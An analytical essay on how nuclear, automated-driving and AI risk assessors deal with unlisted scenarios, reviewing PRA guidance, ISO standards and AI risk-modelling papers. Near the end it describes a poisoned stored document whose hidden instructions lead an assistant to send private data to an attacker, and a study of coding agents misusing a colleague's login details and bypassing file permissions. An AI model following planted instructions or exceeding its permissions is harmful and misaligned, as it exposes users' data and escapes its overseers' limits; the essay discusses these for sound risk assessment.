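Regulators have to decide whether to approve a nuclear waste site, a car that brakes by itself or a change to a reactor before accidents can reveal whether the scenario list was complete. In each of these fields, assessors have settled for a claim weaker than completeness, and the claims differ mainly in how they treat unlisted scenarios.

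### Nuclear power: bounds for the known, barriers for the unknown

An American plant owner who wants to test a pump less often can use a PRA to support the request. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855; Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) explains how the NRC wants owners to deal with whatever the PRA leaves out. It separates known omissions from unknown ones. Known omissions may include earthquakes, accidents during shutdown, or the effects of ageing, which PRAs typically don't cover. Unknown omissions are failures that nobody has recognised as possible.

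When a PRA has a known omission, the owner can add the missing part or narrow the request until the omission no longer matters. For example, if the PRA doesn't cover shutdown, the owner can limit the requested change to equipment that plays no part in shutdown safety. The third option is to show that the omission is too small to affect the decision, which is called screening.

Analysts can screen out some hazards without calculation, such as avalanches at a plant in the middle of a desert. For others, the analyst can use a bounding analysis, which makes worst-case assumptions. For fires in one room, the analyst might assume that every fire destroys all the equipment there and that nobody puts it out. If the fires add almost nothing to the risk even under these assumptions, the analyst can leave them out of the model. If they add too much, the analyst can repeat the calculation with less extreme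 assumptions.

An owner can drop an initiating event that happens less than once in 100 million years, but one that happens up to once in a million years can be dropped only if it meets further conditions. Each omitted accident sequence should contribute less than 1% of the core-damage frequency for its type of hazard, and all of them together less than 5%. Suppose the core-damage frequency is 10⁻⁵ per year and the analyst wants to omit ten sequences of 8 × 10⁻⁸ each. Each is below 1%, but together they make up 8%, so some have to go back in. The 5% limit stops an analyst from splitting a large scenario into pieces small enough to discard, which the filtering method for HHM doesn't prevent.

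Even a bounding analysis covers only outcomes that somebody has thought of. Drouin and colleagues define the bound as the worst credible outcome among the known possible ones, and an outcome is credible if relevant experts can believe in it.

They say that unknown failures "cannot be addressed analytically". That seems too strong for a technology with a long record, because NASA's margins are an analytical estimate of how far such totals fall short. But nobody can model a particular failure without knowing what it is. For unknown failures, the NRC relies instead on defence in depth (several layers of protection, so that safety doesn't depend on any one of them), safety margins, and monitoring after the change. The NRC expanded its guidance on defence in depth in 2018.

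The tank example shows why defence in depth can work against unknown causes. Suppose the company builds a wall around the tank, and the wall contains 99% of overflows. With 3 overflows per 1,000 fills, about 3 in 100,000 fills now send liquid past the wall. If unknown causes made overflows three times as common, the figure would be 9 in 100,000, still far below the original 3 in 1,000. The company gets this protection without identifying the unknown causes or estimating their frequency. But the calculation assumes that the wall works equally well whatever the cause. A lorry that crashed through the wall and into the tank would release liquid that the wall could no longer contain.

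Two other features of the process make the NRC's decisions less sensitive to missing scenarios, although Drouin and colleagues don't present them as remedies for unknown omissions. First, many requests concern only the change in risk. Unlisted scenarios cancel out if they add the same amount of risk before and after the requested change, but not if the change makes them more likely, as the tank's second valve did. Second, the NRC's staff ask for more justification as the calculated risk gets closer to the acceptance guideline. If the true risk were five times higher than calculated, as it was for the early Space Shuttle, a result ten times below the guideline would still pass, but one just below it would not.

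Torbjørn Bjerga, Terje Aven and Roger Flage argue in their chapter of Aven and Zio's *Knowledge in Risk Assessment and Management* (2018) that "completeness uncertainty" is an ambiguous term, and that analysts can in essence treat it as model uncertainty, which is uncertainty about how best to represent the plant. Drouin and colleagues come close to this view themselves when they write that a lack of completeness is "not in and of itself an uncertainty" but a limit on the model's scope.

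The proposal works well for known omissions. A PRA without earthquakes and a PRA with them are two models, and the analyst can compare their results. For unknown omissions, nobody can write down the second model, so the analyst can at most estimate how far the first model's total is likely to be wrong. Changing the category doesn't make that estimate easier.

### Nuclear waste: when the verdict can no longer change

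A new repository for nuclear waste has no accident record, and nobody can test it for as long as it has to last. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019), a safety assessment starts by identifying all the factors that may be relevant to long-term safety and combining them into scenarios. These factors are the features, events and processes mentioned earlier. A layer of clay is a feature, an earthquake is an event and corrosion is a process. Analysts catalogue these factors and decide which ones matter at a particular site.

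Suppose only three entries in a catalogue matter: whether the canisters leak early, whether groundwater moves slowly or fast, and whether someone drills into the site. That gives eight combinations. The analyst might sort them into one expected future, three disturbed futures without drilling, and four with drilling, then calculate the radiation dose for one representative of each class. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Safety Assessment of Radioactive Waste Repositories* describes methods for choosing these representatives. The choice matters because drilling into leaking canisters is presumably much worse than drilling into sound ones.

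But it isn't clear how many classes of scenarios are enough. In their 2018 review, Tosoni and colleagues found no consensus on what comprehensiveness means for generating scenarios. Calculating doses for a few representative scenarios also doesn't show whether the repository is safe. If the dose in one scenario exceeds the limit, the regulator still needs to know how likely that scenario is and whether the dose in another would exceed the limit too.

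Their proposal, described earlier, is to stop adding scenarios when the remaining uncertainty can't change the verdict. Tosoni, Salo and colleagues (2019), in *Comprehensiveness of scenarios in the safety assessment of nuclear waste repositories*, turn this into a calculation by finding a lower and an upper bound on the risk. If both bounds are below the risk limit, the repository is safe, and if both are above it, the repository is unsafe. In either case they count the scenarios as comprehensive. If the limit lies between the bounds, assessors can't yet tell whether the repository is safe.

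They get the bounds from a Bayesian network, a diagram that links the factors and gives each one a few possible states. A scenario is one combination of states, and the risk is the total probability that the dose exceeds a safety threshold:

p = Σ P(scenario) × P(dose exceeds the threshold, given the scenario)

The probabilities on the right are uncertain. When experts disagree, the method allows any weighted average of their views. When the probabilities come from computer simulations, the limited number of runs leaves a range of plausible values. An optimisation then finds the lowest and highest p that these ranges allow.

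Tosoni and colleagues tried the method on a near-surface repository in Belgium, though they stress that this wasn't an actual safety assessment. The bounds were 0.03% and 99%, too far apart to be informative. An adaptive method for choosing which simulations to run narrowed the interval by only 16.4%, to between 3.30% and 86%. Tosoni and colleagues concluded that comprehensiveness might not have been achieved.

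It is still unclear whether the repository would meet any risk limit between 3.30% and 86%. With a limit of 1%, the better sampling would have shown that the repository fails, because that limit lies inside the original interval but below the new one. Showing that the repository was safe would take a much larger reduction in the upper bound. More simulations might help lower the bound, but they can't resolve disagreements between experts about the factors themselves.

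The bounds also apply only to futures that the network can describe. Let q be the probability of a future that it can't, such as one involving a chemical reaction nobody has considered. In such a future the dose might certainly exceed the threshold or certainly stay below it. If L and U are the bounds from the network, the risk could be anywhere between

(1 − q) × L and (1 − q) × U + q

Suppose the network gives bounds of 0.1% and 0.4%, and the limit is 1%. The repository passes, but if q is more than about 0.6%, the upper bound rises above the limit and it is no longer clear whether the repository meets it. A verdict of "unsafe" is much more robust. If the lower bound were 3.30% with the same limit, q would have to be about 70% to overturn the verdict.

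So the test doesn't cover scenarios outside the model unless the analyst adds an estimate of q. With the test, the analyst no longer has to show that the catalogue is complete, only that the missing scenarios have a combined probability below 0.6%. But the catalogue and the simulations provide no evidence for this, so the estimate probably has to come from expert judgement.

### Automated driving: a small unknown area

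A car can be dangerous even when nothing in it is broken. An emergency braking system might mistake a road sign for a vehicle and brake suddenly on a motorway. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) calls the absence of unreasonable risk from system limitations like this one the "safety of the intended functionality". ISO's *Road vehicles* (2019) mainly addressed systems that assist a driver. ISO (2022) replaced it with a full standard, ISO 21448, which covers every level of automation and adds a section on what happens after cars go on sale.

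The 2019 document sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: make it as large as possible | Area 2: improve the car or restrict its use |
| Unknown | Area 4: no action needed | Area 3: search for these scenarios and move them to Area 2 |

Developers don't have to eliminate every scenario in the hazardous areas. In one of ISO's examples, a braking system still reacts to a drink can moving in front of the car, and the developer accepts this because it should happen very rarely. The aim is to shrink the unknown hazardous area "as much as possible with an acceptable level of effort". This is realistic, but a developer could reach the limit of acceptable effort long before finding all the hazards. The developer therefore also has to argue that what remains is small. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from a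 body that develops standards for vehicle testing, describes the required proof as showing that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown, unsafe ones.

"Small" has to refer to how often cars meet these scenarios and how much harm results, not to how many there are. Developers can estimate this by driving, using the same constant-rate formula as for accident-free plant-years. To be confident at level α that the true rate of dangerous incidents is no higher than λ per kilometre, the developer needs an incident-free distance of

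τ = −ln(1 − α) / λ

Suppose human drivers have one serious accident of a given kind per 100 million kilometres, and the developer wants to show that the car is twice as safe. Then 1/λ is 200 million kilometres, and 95% confidence requires about 600 million kilometres without such an accident. A hundred test cars, each driving 100,000 kilometres a year, would need 60 years. A single accident would raise the total to about 950 million kilometres. If the developer then changed the software to prevent a repeat, the earlier kilometres would have been driven by a different version of the car.

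ISO acknowledges that such distances can be impractical and suggests replacing some of the driving with simulation and knowledge from similar systems. But simulated kilometres have the same limit as Garrick's plant simulations, so they are weaker evidence about unknown scenarios than real kilometres are.

Developers can also count events that are more common than accidents, such as false emergency braking. To work out how often a car may brake falsely, ISO multiplies the average distance between rear-end collisions in ordinary traffic by the chance that a false braking causes a collision. Suppose 10 million cars drive 10,000 kilometres each per year and have 20,000 rear-end collisions, or one every 5 million kilometres. If one false braking in ten would cause a collision, the car can brake falsely once every 500,000 kilometres without causing more collisions than ordinary traffic already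 has. Driving that far without a false braking gives only 63% confidence that the car meets this limit. Reaching 95% takes about 1.5 million kilometres, which a test fleet can manage.

This shortcut allows for unknown causes of false braking, because driving on real roads exposes the car to them whether or not anyone has listed them. But it works for only one hazard at a time. Driving a million and a half kilometres without false braking gives little evidence about whether the car will fail to brake for a child, so the developer still needs a complete list of hazards, but not of their causes.

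### Rare events with many different causes

Developers of self-driving cars usually fix each problem they find in testing and then keep driving. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), by the safety engineer Philip Koopman, argues that this may never make a car safe enough if the surprises have a "heavy tail", meaning that there are huge numbers of different rare events. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* explains that each event is so unlikely that it probably isn't in the training data, but their combined risk is too large to ignore.

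Suppose two cars each have one dangerous incident per million kilometres. In car A the incidents come from 10 equally common causes, and in car B from 10,000. The developer drives each car 20 million kilometres and permanently fixes every cause that appears.

| | Causes at the start | Causes found and fixed | Reduction in incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 10 | About 9 | About 86% |
| Car B | 10,000 | About 20 | About 0.2% |

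The developer of car B has fixed twice as many problems but has barely made the car safer. Good–Turing estimation would show the difference, because nearly every incident in car B is of a kind seen only once.

Liu and Feng (2022) describe a similar difficulty on real roads, where developers still face a seemingly endless number of rare but dangerous scenarios after millions of miles of testing. Koopman accepts that developers can do better by generalising from the events they see to whole classes of unusual situations. If each fix in car B dealt with 100 related causes, 20 fixes would remove up to 20% of the incidents. The main question is therefore probably how well fixes generalise.

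The objection is a reason to doubt that finding and fixing problems will soon shrink the unknown area, but it doesn't undermine the mileage formula. If car B somehow completed 600 million representative kilometres without an accident, that would be good evidence of a low accident rate, no matter how many rare causes remained.

Some developers try to find rare scenarios faster than ordinary driving would. Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, says it combines a PRA with a tool called BreakPoint that searches for hazardous scenarios the company hasn't yet encountered. This should help, but the number of scenarios found doesn't show how many are left.

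Identifying an unknown scenario doesn't make it safe either. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Waymo's robotaxis have had trouble with school buses, which are too common to count as rare cases.

### What each claim assumes about unlisted scenarios

None of these claims requires a complete list, but each requires something of the scenarios that are missing from it.

| Claim | What has to be true of unlisted scenarios |
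|---|---|
| Nuclear power: known omissions are small, and barriers and margins cover the rest | They rarely disable the barriers as well |
| Nuclear waste: the remaining uncertainty can't change the verdict | Their combined probability is smaller than the gap between the upper bound and the limit |
| Automated driving: the car has driven far enough without incident | They occur in testing about as often as they will in use |

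Suppose again that nobody has noticed the leak in the tank's supply valve. The wall would contain most of the overflows the leak causes. The conclusive-verdict test could pass the tank by mistake, because a model without the leak gives bounds that are too low. Repeated test fills would probably reveal the leak, since an overflow that happens once in 500 fills has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 1,500. But the testers would have to leave the tank full overnight, as the operator does. If they emptied it every afternoon to save time, they could miss the leak even after 10,000 fills.

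The driving claim is the easiest to check, because developers can compare their test routes with the roads their customers use and keep counting incidents after the cars are on sale. Driving can also reveal scenarios that nobody imagined. However, some of the incidents may hurt people, and the system has to run many times under realistic conditions before anyone can rely on the result. Assessors of a repository that must contain its waste for hundreds of thousands of years can't get that kind of evidence, so they depend much more on the catalogue.

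## How do AI risk models choose their scenarios?

People who assess the risk of AI catastrophe can't observe many catastrophes to see which scenarios occur, so they depend on their list of scenarios. Repository assessors depend on their catalogue in much the same way, but they have had far more time to build it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modeling into two parts. Scenario building traces the steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation assigns a likelihood and a severity to them.

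They find that most published work on AI does one part without the other. Published scenarios "are not yet comprehensive", because each study tends to cover one field, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and often only part of the path to harm. Published estimates mostly measure what an AI model can do, which is only an input to a risk estimate.

Touzet and colleagues suggest borrowing techniques from older industries. They list seven, including fault trees, event trees, FMEA and STPA, with an AI example for each. Their fault tree example works backward from an AI-made disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. The list doesn't include HHM or AFD, although both are meant specifically for finding scenarios that other methods miss.

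### Sampling the hazards of an AI system

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to cover everything a general-purpose AI system might do. They consider it impossible to list every way AI could cause harm, but would rather cover many risks roughly than a few precisely.

Their search method is called aspect-oriented hazard analysis. An aspect is a feature of the system or its surroundings that could contribute to harm, and every aspect belongs to one of four top-level categories.

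| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the system can do | Complex planning |
| Domain knowledge | What the system knows about | Biochemistry |
| Affordances | What the system can reach and act through | Unrestricted internet access |
| Impact domains | Who or what could be harmed | Society's infrastructure |

The categories divide into groups, the groups into aspects, the aspects into clusters of hazards, and the clusters into individual hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues aim for comprehensive coverage only in the top three of these five levels. They describe the individual hazards as "illustrative rather than comprehensive" and expect assessors to add their own. Assessors can get ideas from catalogues of hacking techniques, databases of AI incidents, outside experts, or language models whose suggestions a person has checked. Like the perspectives in HHM,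 the categories may overlap, so assessors who add up the results have to avoid double counting.

For each aspect, the assessor then does a "bottleneck analysis", imagining that aspect at the highest level plausible for the system while everything else stays the same. For example, the assessor might ask what new harm the system could cause if it became much better at planning but gained no new knowledge or access.

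The assessor also looks for harm from incompetence, where a system fails at something people want, such as giving correct medical advice, and from competence, where it succeeds at something they don't want, such as deceiving its users. Because FMEA starts from failures, it could easily miss harm from competence, which Wisakanto and colleagues expect to be the larger of the two.

Finally, the assessor considers how pairs of aspects might interact. Fifty aspects make 1,225 pairs, which is a lot of work to check but possible, and 19,600 groups of three. For groups of three or more, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend collecting known or imaginable threats instead of going through every combination. Their example of a dangerous group is advanced reasoning, detailed cybersecurity knowledge and privileged network access in one system. They say that no two of these would be enough for the attack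 they have in mind, so an assessor who checked only pairs would miss it.

After finding a hazard, the assessor traces how it could lead to harm. Suppose an AI assistant can add outside documents to its stored information. Working forward from this hazard, the assessor might notice that an attacker could plant a document containing hidden instructions. The assistant stores the document, retrieves it weeks later while answering an ordinary question, and follows the instructions to send private data to the attacker. Working backward from a leak of private data, the assessor might find the same path, but might also realise that an employee could give the assistant access to the wrong folder, with no attacker involved.

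Wisakanto and colleagues say that backward tracing also helps check whether the forward analysis is complete. It can reveal a missing path, but finding none is weaker evidence that the analysis is complete, because the same people may overlook the same paths both times.

They describe the overall result as "systematic coverage" of key aspects, which they achieve by sampling the hazards. "Sampling" here means that an assessor picks hazards with the help of a taxonomy. Because the choice isn't random, the assessor can't use the sample to make estimates about the hazards left out. By contrast, an inspector who examines 100 pipes chosen at random and finds 5 cracked can estimate how many of the remaining pipes are cracked. The taxonomy makes the assessor less likely to forget a whole area, but the assessor still can't tell how much is missing within each one.

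Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving an "ample buffer" for risks that nobody is aware of. This resembles NASA's safety margins, but NASA could base their size on decades of launches, and advanced AI has no comparable record.

### Picking a few scenarios from a grid

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, think that Wisakanto and colleagues' approach could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. They study a few in much more detail, in six steps:

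1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Break each one into factors that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, such as its score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).
5. Ask experts how a model with a given score would change each factor.
6. Combine the estimates, including their uncertainty, into an overall estimate of the risk.

For a cyberattack, the expected damage per year is

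number of attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt 20 attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI raised the number of groups to 150 and the success rate to 8%, the expected damage would rise to $240 million a year.

The analyst chooses scenarios by making a grid of actors (who attacks), targets (who suffers the harm) and vectors (how the attack works). Murray and colleagues take the categories from existing lists where they can, so that others can repeat the exercise. Their examples give 560 combinations, presumably from five levels of attacker, 16 sectors of the economy and seven types of attack. Like the eight combinations for the tank, the grid includes only what somebody has already named.

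Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply the method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* and arrive at nine scenarios. They rank attackers by "operational capacity", from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the most capable states).

| Attacker | Scenarios modelled |
|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and business email fraud |
| OC2 | Data theft using bought passwords; stealing login details to sell to other criminals |
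| OC3 | Overloading a company's systems; ransomware against small companies; ransomware against large companies |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure facility; sabotage of a large one |
| OC5 | Espionage |

To get from the grid to this list, they favoured attacks that had been common in the past, removed unrealistic combinations, kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, and dropped near-duplicates.

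These are sensible ways to decide what to study first, but the second could remove some scenarios that AI makes newly possible. For example, Murray and colleagues rule out amateur attacks on critical infrastructure because amateurs generally can't carry them out, and AI might change that. They partly allow for this by pairing small and large targets, which lets them test whether AI helps attackers take on better-defended victims. However, both infrastructure scenarios assume a highly capable attacker.

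The method also has trouble with attacks that don't happen yet. In the cyber report's example, amateurs attack the equipment of a uranium processing plant. Without AI, there are no attackers and no attempts, so the experts have no numbers to scale up. They would have to estimate them from scratch, which is harder. Murray and colleagues call this a "known unknown". They regard entirely new kinds of AI-enabled attack as "unknown unknowns", which need a different modelling approach.

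Murray and colleagues acknowledge this bias towards familiar scenarios in the methodology paper. Their example of an unfamiliar one is an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with a new kind of computer worm. They think the bias may be justified over a 12-month period, because new scenarios probably make up a fairly small part of the risk. That seems plausible for ordinary cybercrime, where criminals already have methods that work. But the claim rests on judgement rather than on measurement, and it becomes weaker over longer periods.

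### How much do the chosen scenarios represent?

Murray and colleagues make two different claims about coverage in the methodology paper. In one place, they say the models have to be "representative of a sufficiently large part of the risk space". In another, they compare their approach with safety cases and describe it as designed to "exhaustively map out all possible risk scenarios". Nine scenarios are not an exhaustive map, even of a grid that leaves out new kinds of attack. The more modest claim fits better with the rest of their work, since they say that they can't provide a figure for "total risk" and that covering much more of it would take many more models.

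AI risk models cover few scenarios in large part because finishing one model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and cybersecurity. Murray and colleagues therefore had human experts estimate AI's effect in only one of their nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, they used language models playing the part of different experts. If those estimates prove reliable, analysts could model many more scenarios, but they would still have to decide which ones.

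A representative set of scenarios may be enough for comparing defences or finding the step of an attack where AI helps most, but setting a limit on total risk is harder. Murray and colleagues suggest working out how each modelled scenario relates to the broader category it stands for, then adjusting the limit to match. Suppose a regulator will accept $1 billion a year of damage from ransomware, and analysts believe the modelled scenario accounts for a quarter of it. The scenario then passes if its damage is below $250 million. But if it accounts for only a tenth, a result of $200 million would pass even though the total was $2 billion. Analysts can therefore use an incomplete list only if they know how much of the total risk it covers, which is the same quantity as NASA's completeness factor.

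Scenarios can also be incomplete on the inside. Suppose an attacker can get into a company's network by tricking an employee, which works 20% of the time, or by exploiting a flaw in its website, which works 10% of the time. If the attacker can try both and the two are independent, the chance of getting in is

1 − (1 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.10) = 28%

Analysts who use this kind of model often add a "leak" term for causes they haven't listed. With a leak of 5%, the result becomes

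1 − (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.10) = 32%

The leak is a small residual category inside the scenario. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledge in a footnote that it is important and that they haven't included every path to success.

The models also reduce the problem by avoiding unnecessary detail. An expert estimating whether a state's hackers will get into a network can draw on a general sense of how often they succeed, including by methods nobody has written down. The most capable attackers often use unknown methods, so for them the cyber report does not split steps such as "initial access" into specific methods. This has the same advantage as using a coarse category such as "the tank overflows" instead of a list of causes, but it depends on the expert actually having the unlisted methods in mind.

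### Covering by logic and covering by collection

Some researchers classify AI risks without estimating them. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) aim for a classification that covers every case. They start by assuming that AI technology has caused society-wide harm, then ask up to five yes-or-no questions about the people who made the technology, moving to the next question only if the answer is "yes".

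| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group mainly accountable for creating the technology? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility |
| Did its creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | Type 4: wilful indifference |
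| Were they mainly acting for a state? | Type 5: criminal weaponisation |

If the answer to every question is yes, the harm belongs to Type 6, state weaponisation. Critch and Russell compare this series of questions to a fault tree and call it exhaustive, because each question has only two possible answers, so every case falls under one of the types. They also describe Type 1 as a hedge in case the other five types don't cover everything. They argue that an earlier classification by Roman Yampolskiy wasn't exhaustive because it assumed that a system's creators shared a single intention.

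They note that a classification can be exhaustive but useless, such as one that sorts disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month. They think a classification is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests ways to prevent them, so they wrote stories to show how each type of risk could happen.

The "production web" story, which belongs to Type 1, is probably the best evidence that the tree helps. Competing companies gradually hand over their management to AI until mining, construction, transport and manufacturing can run without people. No company intends harm, but together they use up the land, water and air that humans need. Someone looking only for a rogue AI or a criminal would have no reason to think of this. But the tree supplied only a heading for harm with no one in charge, and Critch and Russell had to imagine what might go under it.

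The types also don't correspond to particular chains of events. Suppose criminals use a company's AI model to run a ransomware campaign that shuts down hospitals across a country. The harm is Type 3 if the company expected the model to affect society but not to endanger it, and Type 4 if the company foresaw such attacks and released the model anyway to make money. The types are useful for deciding whom to regulate, but a security team trying to stop the attack would need a different list.

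*The AI risk repository* (2024) instead searches systematically for existing documents that classify AI risks and gathers their contents into a database. The first version contained 777 risks from 43 documents. One of the documents is Critch and Russell's paper, so the database includes their exhaustive tree, but it covers much more than the tree's six types.

A catalogue like this has detail that a tree lacks, and assessors can use it to fill in the lower levels of a taxonomy, as Wisakanto and colleagues suggest. It can't contain a risk that nobody has written about. Finding the same risk in several documents is also weaker evidence of completeness than it seems, because researchers read and cite one another. Three of the documents found in the search also share a lead author, Weidinger, and come from Google DeepMind.

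Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, also begins with risks that people already discuss. He picks six: CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control over AI, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. He chose the first three because AI companies already test for them. He then describes each risk along seven dimensions, such as whether someone intends the harm and whether the risk involves one AI system or several, and draws a path from hazard to harm.

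An analyst could also use the dimensions to find scenarios, although Chin mainly uses them to describe ones he has already chosen. Six of the dimensions have two possible values and one has three, which makes 192 combinations. In his entry for CBRN weapons, Chin assumes that someone intends the harm. Changing only that value suggests a different scenario, in which well-meaning scientists use a capable AI model to create a dangerous virus and it escapes from their laboratory. Many of the combinations may be impossible or uninteresting, but an analyst could go through them in an afternoon.

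### What laws and companies require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. It names four systemic risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Developers must also consider other risks. Chin reports that the Code lists characteristics to guide their choice, such as how quickly the harm would develop, whether it could cascade and whether anyone could reverse it. The Code also calls for risk modelling, which it defines as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise.

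The AI Act limits how far this duty extends, because its definition of systemic risk refers to negative effects that are actual or "reasonably foreseeable". This is fair as a matter of law, since nobody can foresee everything. But it means a company could comply fully and still miss an important scenario. What counts as foreseeable also depends partly on how hard people have looked. Once one company publishes a scenario, its competitors will find it harder to argue that they couldn't have foreseen it.

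California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risk. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million. The fine makes the published promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little about finding new scenarios.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries. The median overall score was 18%. On risk identification, which includes choosing scenarios, the median was 16% and OpenAI scored highest, at 32%.

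Most companies track two to four areas of risk and don't explain why they chose those and left out others. Cohere does explain that it excludes radiological and nuclear risks and AI systems that copy themselves because research on how likely they are is still immature. That may justify not quantifying a risk, but it is a poor reason to leave one off the list, because the least studied risks are the most likely to produce surprises.

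Scores for risk modelling ranged from 4% to 41%. Meta scored highest because its framework commits it to mapping the causal pathways to each catastrophic outcome and gives example scenarios, such as an AI system breaking into a well-protected corporate network without human help. xAI came second with 31%, partly for setting out five steps in the development of a biological or chemical weapon. No company published a probability or severity for its scenarios.

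The companies did worst at looking for risks outside their chosen areas. None scored above 10%, and most scored zero. Amazon and G42 mention that red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks". Stelling and colleagues found no company that committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk.

These scores measure what companies promise in public, and a company may do more or less than its framework requires. The scores also depend on the choice of criteria. Stelling and colleagues did the work at SaferAI, the organisation behind the methodology and cyber papers, so it isn't surprising that they give credit for detailed risk modelling. They disclose that SaferAI also helped write G42's framework. But the near-zero scores for finding new risks depend little on fine judgements, because the frameworks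 contained almost nothing to score.

Anthropic's framework came closest to promising coverage. For models that need comprehensive testing, it committed the company to "make a compelling case" that it had mapped "the most likely and consequential threat models". This commitment resembles the Lewis committee's test for reactors, which was whether analysts had left out anything significant, but it gives no figure, such as a factor of two, to define "significant". Anthropic released a new version of its policy while Stelling and colleagues were still writing, so its commitments may have changed.

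Some developers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have also begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Touzet and colleagues warn against treating these as lists of scenarios. A developer writing a safety case looks for the smallest set of evidence that would support the conclusion, and may replace an untestable claim with a similar one that can be tested. The developer could therefore make a convincing case that a model is too weak to help hackers without mapping the ways hackers might use it. If a safety case does include the claim "we have identified all the key hazards", the developer needs a risk model, or something like it, to support that claim.

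| Method | Source of scenarios | Residual category | Stated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRA for AI, by Wisakanto and colleagues | Aspects of the AI system and its surroundings, with additions by the assessor | No; a general buffer instead | "Systematic coverage" through sampling |
| Cyber risk models, by Murray and colleagues | A grid of actors, targets and vectors, cut down to nine scenarios | No; the leak term is zero | Representative scenarios, without entirely new threats |
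| Pathway models, by Chin | Catastrophic risks that people already discuss | No | Six "commonly discussed" risks |
| Decision tree, by Critch and Russell | Yes-or-no questions about accountability | Partly; Type 1 is a hedge | "Exhaustive" for harm to whole societies |
| *The AI risk repository* | A systematic search of existing documents | No | Risks that others have already classified |
| Company frameworks, as scored by Stelling and colleagues | Usually two to four named areas of risk | No | Varies; for Anthropic, the "most likely and consequential" threats |

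## Can an AI risk model claim a complete set of scenarios?

Some people who build AI risk models doubt that their own lists of scenarios cover enough. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), including Murray and Wisakanto, drew on a workshop of 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They write that AI could cause harm in so many ways that any model has to focus on a narrow subset of scenarios. If that subset holds only a fraction of the risk, the model will underestimate the total, so many current methods "may essentially function as lower bound estimates of risk".

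A regulator deciding whether a system is safe enough needs an upper bound on risk instead. Jackson and colleagues also say that there is no objective criterion for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has established lists of attack techniques. Coverage is even harder to judge for loss of control over AI, which has no historical cases to compare with.

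Calling the total a lower bound assumes that the estimates for the listed scenarios are sound, as it did for the Reactor Safety Study. Most current models treat their parameters as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Suppose an attack has two steps, and each works 10% of the time with a weak AI system and 50% of the time with a strong one. If the analyst thinks weak and strong are equally likely, each step works 30% of the time on average, and multiplying the two averages gives 9% for the whole attack. But the attack works 1% of the time with the weak system and 25% with the strong one, so the correct average is 13%. This error makes the total too low, but if experts overestimate how much AI helps attackers, the total could be too high even with half the scenarios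 missing.

### A success scenario for a refund agent

Unlike Kaplan's procedure, none of the AI methods in the previous section starts from a full description of success (S0). The procedure works fairly well for a narrow use of AI. Suppose an online shop has a general-purpose AI model handle its refunds. In S0, a customer asks for a refund, and the model confirms who the customer is, finds the order and applies the returns policy. It refunds the right amount to the original card, passes cases it can't settle to an employee, and does nothing else.

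| What must happen for success | Some departures |
|---|---|
| The agent confirms the customer's identity | A thief claims a refund through a stolen account |
| The agent applies the returns policy | It refuses a valid claim, or accepts a coat returned a year late |
| The agent pays the right amount to the original card | It pays twice, or pays a card that the customer names in the chat |
| An employee decides the hard cases | The employee gets too many and approves them unread |
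| The agent does nothing else | It shows one customer another customer's order |

The last row covers the most scenarios. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested coding agents for "overeagerness", which means acting beyond what the user asked for. Each of the three recent models they tested did worst on a different behaviour: misusing a colleague's login details, bypassing file permissions, or treating a question about a problem as an instruction to fix it. A refund agent might likewise pay a customer who only asked whether an order qualified. An analyst listing ways refunds go wrong could easily miss this, but the "does nothing else" row includes it, along with actions nobody has thought of.

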